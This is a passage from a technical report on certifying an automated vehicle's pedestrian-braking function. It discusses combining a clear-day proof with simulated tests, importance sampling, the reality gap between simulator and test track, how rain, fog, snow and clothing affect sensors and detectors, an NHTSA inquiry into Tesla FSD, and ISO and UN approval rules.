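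The tests can reveal only errors that show up in the simulator. If the simulator runs the car's actual software on the same kind of computer, it can expose a verifier bug or a rounding problem. It can't expose a false assumption about the camera if the simulated camera rests on the same assumption. Suppose 3 percentage points of a 10% doubt about the proof come from such shared assumptions. The tests can then reduce only the other 7 points, and the total rises from 16,540 to about 22,850.

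At the simulator prices used earlier, the best choice is to run all 23,966 clear-day tests for about $400, because the claim then no longer depends on an estimate of the doubt about the proof. The table is useful when tests are much more expensive, as on a test track, or when the target is much stricter. Even if the doubt is below 4%, about 3,000 clear-day tests are worth running. They would show with 95% confidence that the function fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 clear-day encounters, which protects against gross mistakes such as installing the wrong network.

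A failure on a clear day means more than a failure in rain, because the proof rules out clear-day failures, while the assessor may have planned for one or two in rain. In the Bayesian calculation, a single genuine clear-day failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero.

Engineers should first check whether the encounter satisfied all of the proof's assumptions. If it didn't, the proof may still be right, but leakage may be higher than they estimated. If it did, they should run the same images through the verified network in the arithmetic that the proof assumed. A correct output suggests that the network in the car differs from the verified one. If the output is wrong, the verifier certified a set containing a counterexample, which casts doubt on every other proof from that verifier and from any tool that shares its code.

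The failure still counts, whatever the explanation. If visibility turns out to have been below the limit for clear day, for example, the assessor should record the failure under fog. Until the engineers find the cause, clear day is not a proved region, and the function needs the full 29,956 tests again.

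## Running the remaining tests in simulation

The proof covers clear daytime conditions, so the braking function still has to pass 5,990 encounters at night and in rain, snow and fog. At 30 seconds each, these encounters take a single graphics processor about two days to run. The result is useful only if the simulated encounters occur in realistic proportions, the rule for counting a run as a failure is sound, and the function fails in the simulator wherever it would fail on the road.

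### From a random encounter to a verdict

For each run, a program first draws the condition: night in 60% of runs, rain in 30%, snow in 7.5% and fog in 2.5%. These are the operational profile's weights, rescaled to leave out clear day. The program then draws the street, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's clothing, path and timing. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes encounters in Scenic, a programming language in which a range can replace a number. In the paper's scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and walks on. Every value in a range is equally likely to be picked, which suits a search for failures but not an estimate of how often they occur.

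The full driving software then controls the simulated car, from processing the sensor data to applying the brakes. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues argue for testing the whole system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), because faults often arise where one component passes its output to another.

The assessor should write down the rule for judging runs before the first run starts. Fremont and colleagues required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. Their car extends 2.1 metres forward from its centre but only 0.95 metres to the side, so the rule required a gap of 40 centimetres in front of the bumper but more than 1.5 metres beside the door. Some runs therefore broke the rule even though the car never came close to hitting anyone. Measuring from the surface of the car would avoid this.

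A run can also differ from the encounter that the program drew. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta use an automatic monitor that checks whether the car obeyed the safety rule and whether the run matched the intended scenario, which gives four possible outcomes. If the car slows down early for another reason and the pedestrian has crossed before it arrives, the run contains no demand, so it isn't a pass and the program should draw a replacement. But if the car swerves onto the pavement and hits the pedestrian there, the run has also left its scenario, and replacing it would hide a failure. A cautious rule counts every collision as a failure and replaces only harmless runs that left their scenario. It should also count a frozen run as a failure unless the engineers can trace the fault to the simulator.

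The stopping rule, also fixed in advance, is 5,990 runs without a failure or about 9,500 with at most one.

The log should record how each failure happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the effect of recording only the number of failures. Their example is a safety monitor that can either miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, with a target of about 1 error in 9 billion decisions. The missing detail had no effect as long as the monitor made no errors. In one case, the monitor made its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignored the type of error then needed about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who took it into account needed about 10 trillion.

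The difference arises because a good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so a cautious assessor treats even one as strong evidence that the monitor is bad. These are worst-case figures for an extreme target, but a log for the braking function should at least record pedestrians the car never detected separately from those it detected too late.

### Importance sampling

Passing the test shows that the failure rate is below a limit, but not what the rate is. Developers also want an estimate, for instance to compare two versions of the software. O'Kelly and colleagues give the number of plain random runs needed to estimate a small probability *p* with a relative error *ε* as about

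1/(*pε*²).

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes 1,000,000 simulation runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10.

Importance sampling gets a similar number of failures from fewer runs by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real use. To correct for this, each failure counts in proportion to

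(probability of the encounter in real use) / (probability of the encounter in the test).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these factors over all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

A function that fails in 1 of 50 foggy encounters and never anywhere else just meets the pooled target. If the program draws fog in 50% of runs instead of 0.5%, each failure in fog is weighted by 0.5/50, or 0.01. Among 9,900 runs, about 4,950 are in fog and about 99 of those fail. The estimate is 99 × 0.01 / 9,900, or 0.0001, and its error is again about 10%. Importance sampling has reduced the number of runs by a factor of 100.

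It doesn't shorten the failure-free test, however, because the bound from that test depends on the condition with the fewest runs for its weight.

The estimate can be wrong if the function also fails in a condition that the program seldom draws. If it fails in 1 of 100 encounters in snow, the true rate rises by 0.00015 to 0.00025, two and a half times the target. If the program draws the conditions other than fog in their usual proportions, about 75 of the 9,900 runs are in snow, and there is a 47% chance that none of them fails. In that case the estimate stays at about 0.0001, and its calculated error stays at about 10% because the calculation uses only the failures that occurred. A single failure in snow would count as 1.99 failures, compared with 0.01 for a failure in fog, and would raise the estimate to 0.0003.

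A proof for clear day makes this mistake less likely. It lowers the number of plain runs from 1,000,000 to 200,000, but the fog-heavy test still takes 9,900 runs, because half of them are in fog either way. The other half no longer consists mostly of clear days, so about 380 runs are in snow instead of 75, and the chance of seeing no failure in snow falls from 47% to 2%.

### Learning where the failures are

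In practice, engineers don't know beforehand which encounters will cause failures, so O'Kelly and colleagues search for them with the cross-entropy method. A program runs a batch of random encounters and gives each a danger score, such as the shortest time to collision at any point in the run. It then picks out the most dangerous encounters (usually between 1% and 20%) and shifts the probabilities so that similar ones become more common in the next batch. After several rounds, it runs a final batch and corrects the result with the factors described above.

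They tested a neural network that drove on a simulated highway among other cars, whose behaviour they had modelled on recorded American traffic. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. This speedup is much smaller than the factor of 100 in the fog example, where the engineer already knew which condition to sample.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied the idea to errors in perception. They took a detector trained on real traffic images and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it found. They then trained a small network to predict the chance of detection from 14 numbers that describe an obstacle's type, its position and how much of it is hidden. In the simulator, this perception error model replaces the camera and the detector. At each moment the program draws "detected" or "missed" with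 the predicted probability. The simulator therefore doesn't have to produce realistic images, which would make a run take about ten times as much computation.

In their test, a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, and the car in front brakes suddenly. They compared three ways of drawing the detector's errors:

| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
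| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection by coin flip | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection by coin flip | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned | 100 (after 1,000 for learning) | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The coin-flip method produced the most crashes and by far the worst estimate. It makes the detector miss the other car half the time at every distance, even where a miss does no harm. The real detector seldom makes such errors. If it misses 1% of the time, each unnecessary miss multiplies the run's factor by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and a typical crash contains dozens of them. The coin-flip method almost never produced the crashes that are most likely with the real detector, in which it works well until the cars are close and then misses several times in a row. The learned method produces mainly crashes of that kind.

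Nobody knows the true probability in this example. The coin-flip estimate from 100 runs had a reported standard error of only 18%, but it is more than 30 orders of magnitude below the learned estimate. Many failures and a small error bar are therefore not enough to show that an estimate is right.

The learned estimate is not a realistic crash probability either. The program draws each miss separately, which ignores the correlation between neighbouring frames. The 14 numbers also leave out the weather and the time of day, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. An error model for pedestrian braking in snow would need both.

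*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two learned methods to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while perception errors distort that vehicle's apparent position. Both methods found failures where plain sampling found none. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use methods such as subset simulation, which reaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of runs are risky, a tenth of those are very risky, and so on for four stages, the probability of reaching the last stage is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The practitioners' main complaint was that these methods work poorly when an encounter has many variables.

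*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximate model to choose which cases to run in the slower full simulation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a limited number of runs, which a safety case would need.

### Reusing runs for different routes

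Another way to save runs is to use each one more than once. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, published in October 2026 by Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues at Berkeley, describes a method that tests a car on separate road elements and combines the results for longer routes. The researchers ran a neural-network driver 1,000 times on each of four elements: a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. From these 4,000 runs, they estimated how often the driver would obey four rules about speed and steering, such as making at most one near-stop, on seven composite routes.

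A car arriving at an intersection from a straight road has a different speed and angle from a car that starts there at random. The method corrects for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to the intersection runs whose starting positions and speeds resemble those at the end of the straight road. It also tracks relevant earlier events, such as whether the car has already made the one near-stop it is allowed.

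The researchers compared the 28 estimates with 1,000 runs of each complete route. Most differed by 0.02 to 0.05, and the average difference was 0.039. Some of that is random variation in the comparison runs, which can easily be off by 0.03. The largest difference was 0.116, for a route with its elements in random order, where the method estimated a probability of 0.43 and the complete runs gave 0.31. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between how the car left one element and how the runs on the next began.

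Differences of this size may be acceptable early in development, when engineers want quick feedback on many routes. But even 0.02 is 200 times the failure target in the running example. The experiment also doesn't show how the method handles rare events, because 1,000 runs would probably not include a 1-in-10,000 event. With the same total computing time per route, the two methods were about equally precise, so the saving comes entirely from reusing the runs.

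### Comparing the simulator with a test track

All these methods estimate how often the function fails in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways this failure rate can differ from the real one. A simulator that is too easy gives false confidence, and one that is too hard or otherwise unrealistic gives false alarms. The difference can come from the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, its brakes and steering, or the computer that runs the software. Measuring only how realistic the images look doesn't show whether the car would brake, but only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour.

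Fremont and colleagues compared outcomes directly. They built a simulated copy of a Californian test track and ran 1,294 versions of the hesitating pedestrian, of which 2% broke their distance rule. They then selected seven versions and repeated them on the real track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
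| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 14 |

One of the five unsafe track runs ended in a collision, after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the exception among the safe versions, which matters more for certification, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres, measured from its centre.

The figure of 14 out of 15 is weak evidence about ordinary encounters, because Fremont and colleagues chose three of the five safe versions for being close to failing. Even if the 15 runs had been a random sample, up to 28% of simulated passes could still be unsafe on the track, at 95% confidence.

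Repeated tests didn't always give the same result. In five track runs of one version, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. The researchers then fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator. At the worst moment, the simulated and real journeys differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same test differed from each other by about 1 to 4. Possible causes included errors in GPS and in the dummy's timing, sparser simulated lidar data, a different computer, and a slight slope that the simulator may have modelled badly. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough by itself to support guarantees about the real car. The software and the simulator are now old, so these figures may not apply to current versions.

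### Why more runs don't remove the bias

Suppose the braking function really fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters outside clear day, twice the rate that the pooled target allows there. The simulator makes pedestrians too easy to see, so only a tenth of these failures occur in simulation. The function then has a 55% chance of passing all 5,990 runs, compared with 0.25% in a perfect simulator. A longer test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number:

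| Simulated runs | Expected failures | 95% range for the rate, per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

The true rate is 10 per 10,000. More runs reduce the random error but not the bias, because every run uses the same models of light, sensors and brakes.

An assessor can allow for the bias by adding it to the bound. Let *m* be the share of encounters that the function passes in the simulator but would fail on the road. Then

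real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *m*.

If *m* is allowed half of the permitted rate of 1 in 2,000, it can be at most 1 in 4,000. Showing this directly at 95% confidence takes about 12,000 encounters, each run both in the simulator and in reality, with none that passes in the simulator but fails in reality. But 5,990 real encounters without a failure would be enough to support the claim without a simulator. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for a full day to set up and complete about 25 track runs, so 12,000 runs would take 480 days at that pace.

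A cheaper approach is to compare the simulator with the track on encounters that are hard enough to produce frequent failures. If the function fails in 30% of them on the track and 20% in the simulator, the real rate is 1.5 times the simulated one. To be cautious, the assessor could assume a factor of 3 and require about 18,000 failure-free runs instead of 5,990. At the simulator prices used earlier, these would cost about $300. The weakness is assuming that the factor also holds for ordinary encounters. That assumption fails if the simulator leaves out a cause of failure, such as road salt on the lens, because no number of runs will then produce failures from that cause.

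Engineers can also check the parts of the simulator separately, for example by comparing measured and simulated braking distances. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small model errors can propagate and significantly change a simulation's outcome, so accurate parts don't guarantee accurate test results. Engineers also have to choose the right quantities to compare. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), for instance, argues that they should judge simulated rain by its effect on perception as well as by its nominal intensity.

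### The ISO standard for simulators

In November 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026 on the "qualification of virtual test environments". It is the first international standard for deciding whether a simulator is trustworthy enough for such tests. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard provides for qualifying a simulator at three levels: its performance, how it is developed and how testers use it. For pedestrian braking, evidence of performance could include the test-track comparisons described above. Engineers could document how they check each new version of the simulator, and testers could show that they ran it only in conditions for which it had been validated. A simulator validated for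 night conditions, for example, would not automatically qualify for fog.

The ISO standard supports the new United Nations rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. These rules require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible. According to Highways News, following the standard can support an application for approval but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

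## Rain, snow, fog and hard-to-see pedestrians

Under the pooled target, the running example needs only about 449 simulated encounters in snow and 150 in fog, because both are rare. But the sensors work badly in snow and fog, and engineers have few recordings of either to check a simulator against. The clear-day proof doesn't cover these conditions, and extending it would be much harder than proving the clear-day case.

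### What rain, fog and snow do to the sensors

Rain and fog weaken a sensor's signal on its way to the pedestrian and back. The loss depends largely on the drops' size relative to the wavelength. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that fog droplets scatter a lidar's infrared light strongly because they are about as large as its wavelength. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long and pass through fog almost unchanged.

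Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, give standard formulas for this loss. For a pedestrian 26 metres away, the dry stopping distance in the running example, the formulas give:

| Weather | Radar signal lost | Lidar signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (16 mm an hour) | 9% | 8% |
| Extreme rain (98 mm an hour) | 30% | 24% |
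| Dense fog (visibility 20 m) | 8% | 99.995% |

Measurements show that rain has a large effect on lidar, although these figures imply that ordinary heavy rain should hardly affect it. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested sensors in a hall with artificial rain and fog. The lidar returned about 14,000 points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres. Puddles deflected some of the beams, and drops close to the sensor sent back false echoes.

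Weihmayr and colleagues call these secondary effects. They also include water on the sensor and changes in how well the pedestrian reflects the signal. Most existing models leave them out. A simulator that only weakens the lidar signal in rain would therefore make pedestrians too easy to detect, and the function could pass tests it should fail.

Radar detected the test car in all of Sezgin and colleagues' conditions, but it also detected the rain, up to 5 metres away in rain of 16 millimetres an hour and up to 11 metres away at 98 millimetres an hour. Radar provides much less detail than lidar. To count their pedestrian dummy as detected, Weihmayr and colleagues required ten points from the lidar but only one recurring point from the radar, which is enough to show that something is there but not that it is a person.

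Snowflakes also cause false lidar echoes, but according to *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021), flakes more than 10 metres away have little effect. Heavy snowfall covered the sensors in as little as three minutes during the recording of *RADIATE* (2020), a dataset of driving in bad weather. After rain stops, other vehicles still throw up spray from the wet road, which disturbs lidar more than radar, according to *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021).

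Cameras need outside light, while lidar and radar supply their own. In the dark, a camera often lengthens its exposure, which blurs anything that moves. Glare from low sun or oncoming headlights can turn part of the image white, erasing the detail there. Sezgin and colleagues ran a standard detector on their camera images, and it often missed the test car at night, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The test was hard because the car's own lamps were the only light.

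### Dark and reflective clothing

Dark clothes reflect little of a headlight's beam, so a pedestrian wearing them at night barely stands out from the background. Reflective strips send the beam straight back, and the camera may record a few bright bars with no visible body around them. Human drivers recognise the moving bars as a person. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) tests whether automatic braking systems do too.

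The researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 miles per hour toward an adult dummy crossing a dark track. They changed its clothing and the street lighting, up to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends for a crosswalk. Two of the cars slowed by these average amounts with their low beams on:

| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
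| Honda CR-V, no lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, no lighting | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in all but one run, so the task was feasible with 2023 technology. IIHS doesn't know why the Honda and the Mazda failed to respond to the strips. All three are ordinary cars with driver assistance, so the results are weak evidence of how often a self-driving car with lidar would fail.

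The results do show how misleading a narrow set of tests can be. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night tests, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. More light didn't always help. With the dummy in white, the CR-V slowed by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. Testing only the darkest and brightest settings would have missed its best result, and could also miss a car's worst.

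In the running example, suppose that 1% of the pedestrians the car meets on clear nights wear such strips and that the function misses all of them. Clear nights account for 12% of encounters, so these failures alone make up 0.12% of all encounters, 12 times the target. If the simulator includes such clothing and reproduces its effect on the camera, the 3,594 night tests would include about 36 people with strips and would expose the fault. Otherwise, the function could pass every test.

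According to an IIHS analysis of crash records, automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

### Five detectors trained on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how well five camera-based detectors perform in conditions missing from their training data. Three were versions of YOLO, a fast detector common in driving research, and the other two were Faster R-CNN and DETR. The team trained all five on 12,424 clear daytime images, then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from a second dataset.

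Their score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box closely enough. The table gives the relative drop in this score from clear days, with the range across the five detectors:

| Condition | Images | People labelled | Drop, average of four classes | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 238 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
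| Rain | 1,661 | 1,826 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 496 | 778 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 829 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

DETR had the largest average drop, 62.9%, at night. This average overstates the problem for pedestrians because it weights cars, buses, trucks and people equally, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. At night, scores fell by 77–88% for buses and 73–91% for trucks, but by 22–34% for cars. Buses were also the weakest class in rain and snow, with drops of 45–68%, while scores for cars fell by at most 15% in rain and barely changed in snow.

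For braking, the share of people the detector finds matters more than its combined score. YOLO11m, the best detector on clear days, found 55% of the labelled people in clear daylight, 47% in snow, 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 36% at night. These figures come from single images and include people who are far away or partly hidden. A car gets many images of each pedestrian as it approaches, so the share of people missed here is not the rate at which it would fail to brake.

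The small drop in fog is surprising. Sezgin and colleagues found that daytime fog badly harmed camera detection, but at a visibility of only about 8 metres. Road images labelled "fog" may show a much thinner haze, so a result for "fog" means little without the visibility in metres. The labels may also omit people whom fog hides completely. The clear and bad-weather images also come from different datasets, with different cameras and streets, so weather may not have caused all of the drop.

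Mahin and colleagues mainly tested how detectors respond to conditions absent from their training data, to separate a detector's robustness from the benefit of extra training. A manufacturer would also train on rain, snow and night, and the detector would probably do better. Ghalan and colleagues' steering networks improved with this kind of training.

### How much real data a claim would need

Datasets of real recordings like this one are too small to prove much about rare failures. If a function handled all 496 snow images correctly, and each image counted as an independent encounter, the test would show only that its failure rate in snow is below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 60 times the target of 1 in 10,000.

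A 0.6% failure rate would just meet the pooled target, which allows the function to fail in up to 0.67% of snowy encounters. A per-condition target would require 29,956 encounters. However, the 496 images support a weaker bound than 0.6%, because an image is not equivalent to an encounter and several images may come from the same drive.

Other datasets contain no more bad-weather driving. *RADIATE* has 34 minutes of driving in snow, and its makers labelled three of them. They recorded fog whenever they happened to find it, because it is rare in most places and hard to predict.

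A fleet would have to drive about 2 billion miles to collect 29,956 encounters with pedestrians in snow, ten times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by 2026. This assumes the earlier rate of one pedestrian in the car's path per 1,000 miles, with 1.5% of those encounters in snow, or one about every 67,000 miles. The same number in fog would take about 6 billion miles. Sending cars to snowy cities would shorten the distance, but the encounters would then reflect those cities' streets and snow.

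### Why proof is also weakest here

A proof that covered every possible snowfall would be especially valuable when tests are scarce. To attempt one, an engineer first has to describe the images that the weather can produce. The blended images that Ghalan and colleagues used can't describe rain this way, because two images of the same street in the same shower show streaks in different places. A blend with one of these images covers only its pattern of streaks, at varying strengths.

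The engineer could describe each streak separately by its position, length and brightness. But a thousand streaks would add about 4,000 unknowns to the verification problem, roughly a third of the number of pixel values in a 64 by 64 colour image. The pattern would also change again in the next frame.

The standard formula for fog accounted for about 85% of the variation in the road area of the simulator's fog images, but Ghalan and colleagues abandoned it because the steering network responded too strongly to the images it produced. Formulas for night had the same problem. Engineers checking a weather model for a proof or simulation should therefore compare the network's responses as well as the images.

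Real photographs didn't solve the problem either. The bad-weather dataset that Mahin and colleagues used pairs each image with a clear view of the same place, but the two come from separate drives. The camera has moved slightly and other things in the scene have changed, so blending the two images would mix these differences with the effect of the weather.

Conditions can also occur together. Snowflakes that look pale grey in daylight shine in headlights at night, so an engineer would need images of snow at night as well as images of snow by day and of dark roads. Combinations also require more computation. If the range of each condition's strength is divided into 16 pieces, two conditions that vary separately need 256 pieces at every camera position, and three need 4,096. Ghalan and colleagues leave rain, snow, glare, dust and all combinations to future work.

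Testing combinations of conditions multiplies the number of tests. In *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025) simulated an off-road vehicle that had to stop for a herd of animals. They tested eight versions of the software only once in each combination of four times of day and four kinds of weather, for a total of 128 tests. Eleven tests met all the requirements for detection, comfort, speed control and avoiding collisions, none of them at 4 p.m. or midnight.

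Samak and colleagues suggest limiting the vehicle to mornings and early afternoons, with extra caution in snow. The time limit has good support, since the vehicle avoided a collision in 81% of the tests at 10 a.m. but only about 20% of those at 4 p.m. and midnight. The advice about snow is based on a difference of one test, because the vehicle met all the requirements in 2 of 32 tests in snow and 3 of 32 in each of the other kinds of weather.

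### An investigation into late warnings

Samak and colleagues suggest keeping the vehicle out of conditions it can't handle, but this works only if something recognises those conditions in time. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, recognises such conditions in time. FSD relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to be ready to take over. A separate feature is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

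The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 and summarised its first phase in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Gaps in Tesla's data may also have led to under-reporting.

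NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. This now covers about 3.2 million cars, and the agency must complete it before seeking a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026) in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which conditions it can't recognise, and how long it takes to issue a warning. The agency also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", since Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

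NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as under way. NHTSA has therefore raised a concern but not established a defect. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility.

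### What a developer can do

Removing snow and fog from the ODD lowers the number of remaining tests under the pooled target from 5,990 to 5,501. But snow can start while a car is on the road, so the assessor also has to test whether the car detects it. Suppose every pedestrian the car would have met in snow or fog still counts as a demand, and the car passes if it has already stopped somewhere safe or brakes in time. These demands still make up 2% of the total and need about 600 tests, so removing snow and fog no longer reduces the number of tests.

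Excluding bad weather makes those tests easier to pass, because detecting snowfall is easier than detecting a person in it. With a separate target for each weather condition, exclusion could also reduce the number of tests by almost 60,000, if the regulator accepts a looser limit for failures at the onset of bad weather.

An operator can keep cars parked when the forecast predicts snow, but fog comes with less warning. While the car is driving, Sezgin and colleagues' monitor rates each sensor as good, moderate or poor from measurements such as image contrast and lidar point density. A detector's own confidence scores are a weaker warning sign because a missed pedestrian has no score at all, although Mahin and colleagues found that the scores of the YOLO detectors matched their accuracy well in all weather. Even a timely warning leaves some risk, because a driverless car still has to find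 a place to stop and may meet pedestrians on the way.

Slowing down leaves the number of tests unchanged but makes the function more likely to pass them and a collision less harmful. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car that can detect a pedestrian only 20 metres away in fog can stop in time from 10.8 metres per second (39 km/h) on a wet road, or 8 metres per second on snow. A lower speed won't prevent a collision if the software never recognises the person. The Honda and the Mazda were travelling at only 40 km/h and didn't slow at all for the dummy with reflective strips. A slow car may also be hit from behind by a driver who can't see it in the fog.

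Adding radar can help detect pedestrians, because it keeps most of its signal in fog that almost completely blocks lidar. If a camera and a radar each independently missed 1 in 50 pedestrians in fog, both would miss the same person in 1 of 2,500 encounters. That would meet a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for fog but not a per-condition target of 1 in 10,000. The misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since a parked van can hide a person from both sensors. A new sensor doesn't reduce the number of tests, because engineers have to repeat the earlier ones with the changed system. They also need a realistic simulation of the new sensor in bad weather.

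Targeted recordings from real snow and from weather halls are most useful for correcting the simulator, because there will never be enough of them to support the claim by themselves. Weihmayr and colleagues adjusted the standard formulas using a limited number of measurements and found that the adjusted formulas predicted a sensor's detection range better than the originals. Their method could spare engineers much of the retesting after a change of sensor. However, they measured a motionless dummy at up to 44 metres, which is beyond the car's wet stopping distance of 36 metres but well short of the 64 metres it needs on snow. Drivers who go looking for bad weather also collect an unrepresentative sample.

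**A separate target for each condition** gives fog the same importance as clear night. The other four responses can make the car safer in fog, but under a pooled target the developer has little reason to pay for them because fog accounts for so few encounters. A separate target raises the number of simulated fog tests from 150 to 29,956. At the earlier prices these tests would cost only about $500, but they all depend on the same model of fog and share its errors.

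A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for each condition is more realistic for now. Engineers would also have to compare the simulator with measurements taken at several visibilities and with pedestrians wearing dark and reflective clothing. A developer who can't make that comparison for dense fog should exclude dense fog, and then has to show that the car can tell it from thin fog.

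## Presenting the evidence for approval and redoing it after an update

To get approval, a developer must combine the clear-day proof, the test results and the allowances for error in one safety case. An authority then decides whether the argument is sound and which tests to repeat. Later changes, such as retraining the network, can invalidate part of the evidence.

### What the standards and regulations require

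Three industry standards are relevant to the braking function. The goal of ISO 21448 is to minimise known and unknown unsafe scenarios, according to Zhao and colleagues' survey of formal certification methods. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, encourages evidence from real operation, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). A developer can offer a proof as evidence under these standards but has to justify any testing it replaces.

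Aviation's software standard has a supplement, DO-333, that lets developers prove some properties of a program instead of testing them, and Airbus has replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs. But those proofs concern ordinary code with a written specification, and a pedestrian detector has no such specification.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear how much of a manufacturer's own checking would count toward certification. Under the new United Nations rules, the manufacturer would have to argue in the safety case for how much it should count. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts set no fixed test procedures but require evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Because there is no official number of tests to reduce, the manufacturer has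 to persuade the authority that a proof and 5,990 tests are as good as 29,956 tests alone.

The authority can also run its own tests. The European Commission's proposed explanation of the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lets assessors consider the safety case's claims when they choose these tests. A manufacturer who claims the function can't fail on clear days should therefore expect clear-day tests.

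Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notification dated 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation passes unless more than a fifth of them do. The guidance on what evidence to submit is still a draft, which may be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate agreement, under which each country decides whether to adopt the matching global regulation.

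### The European Union's existing rules

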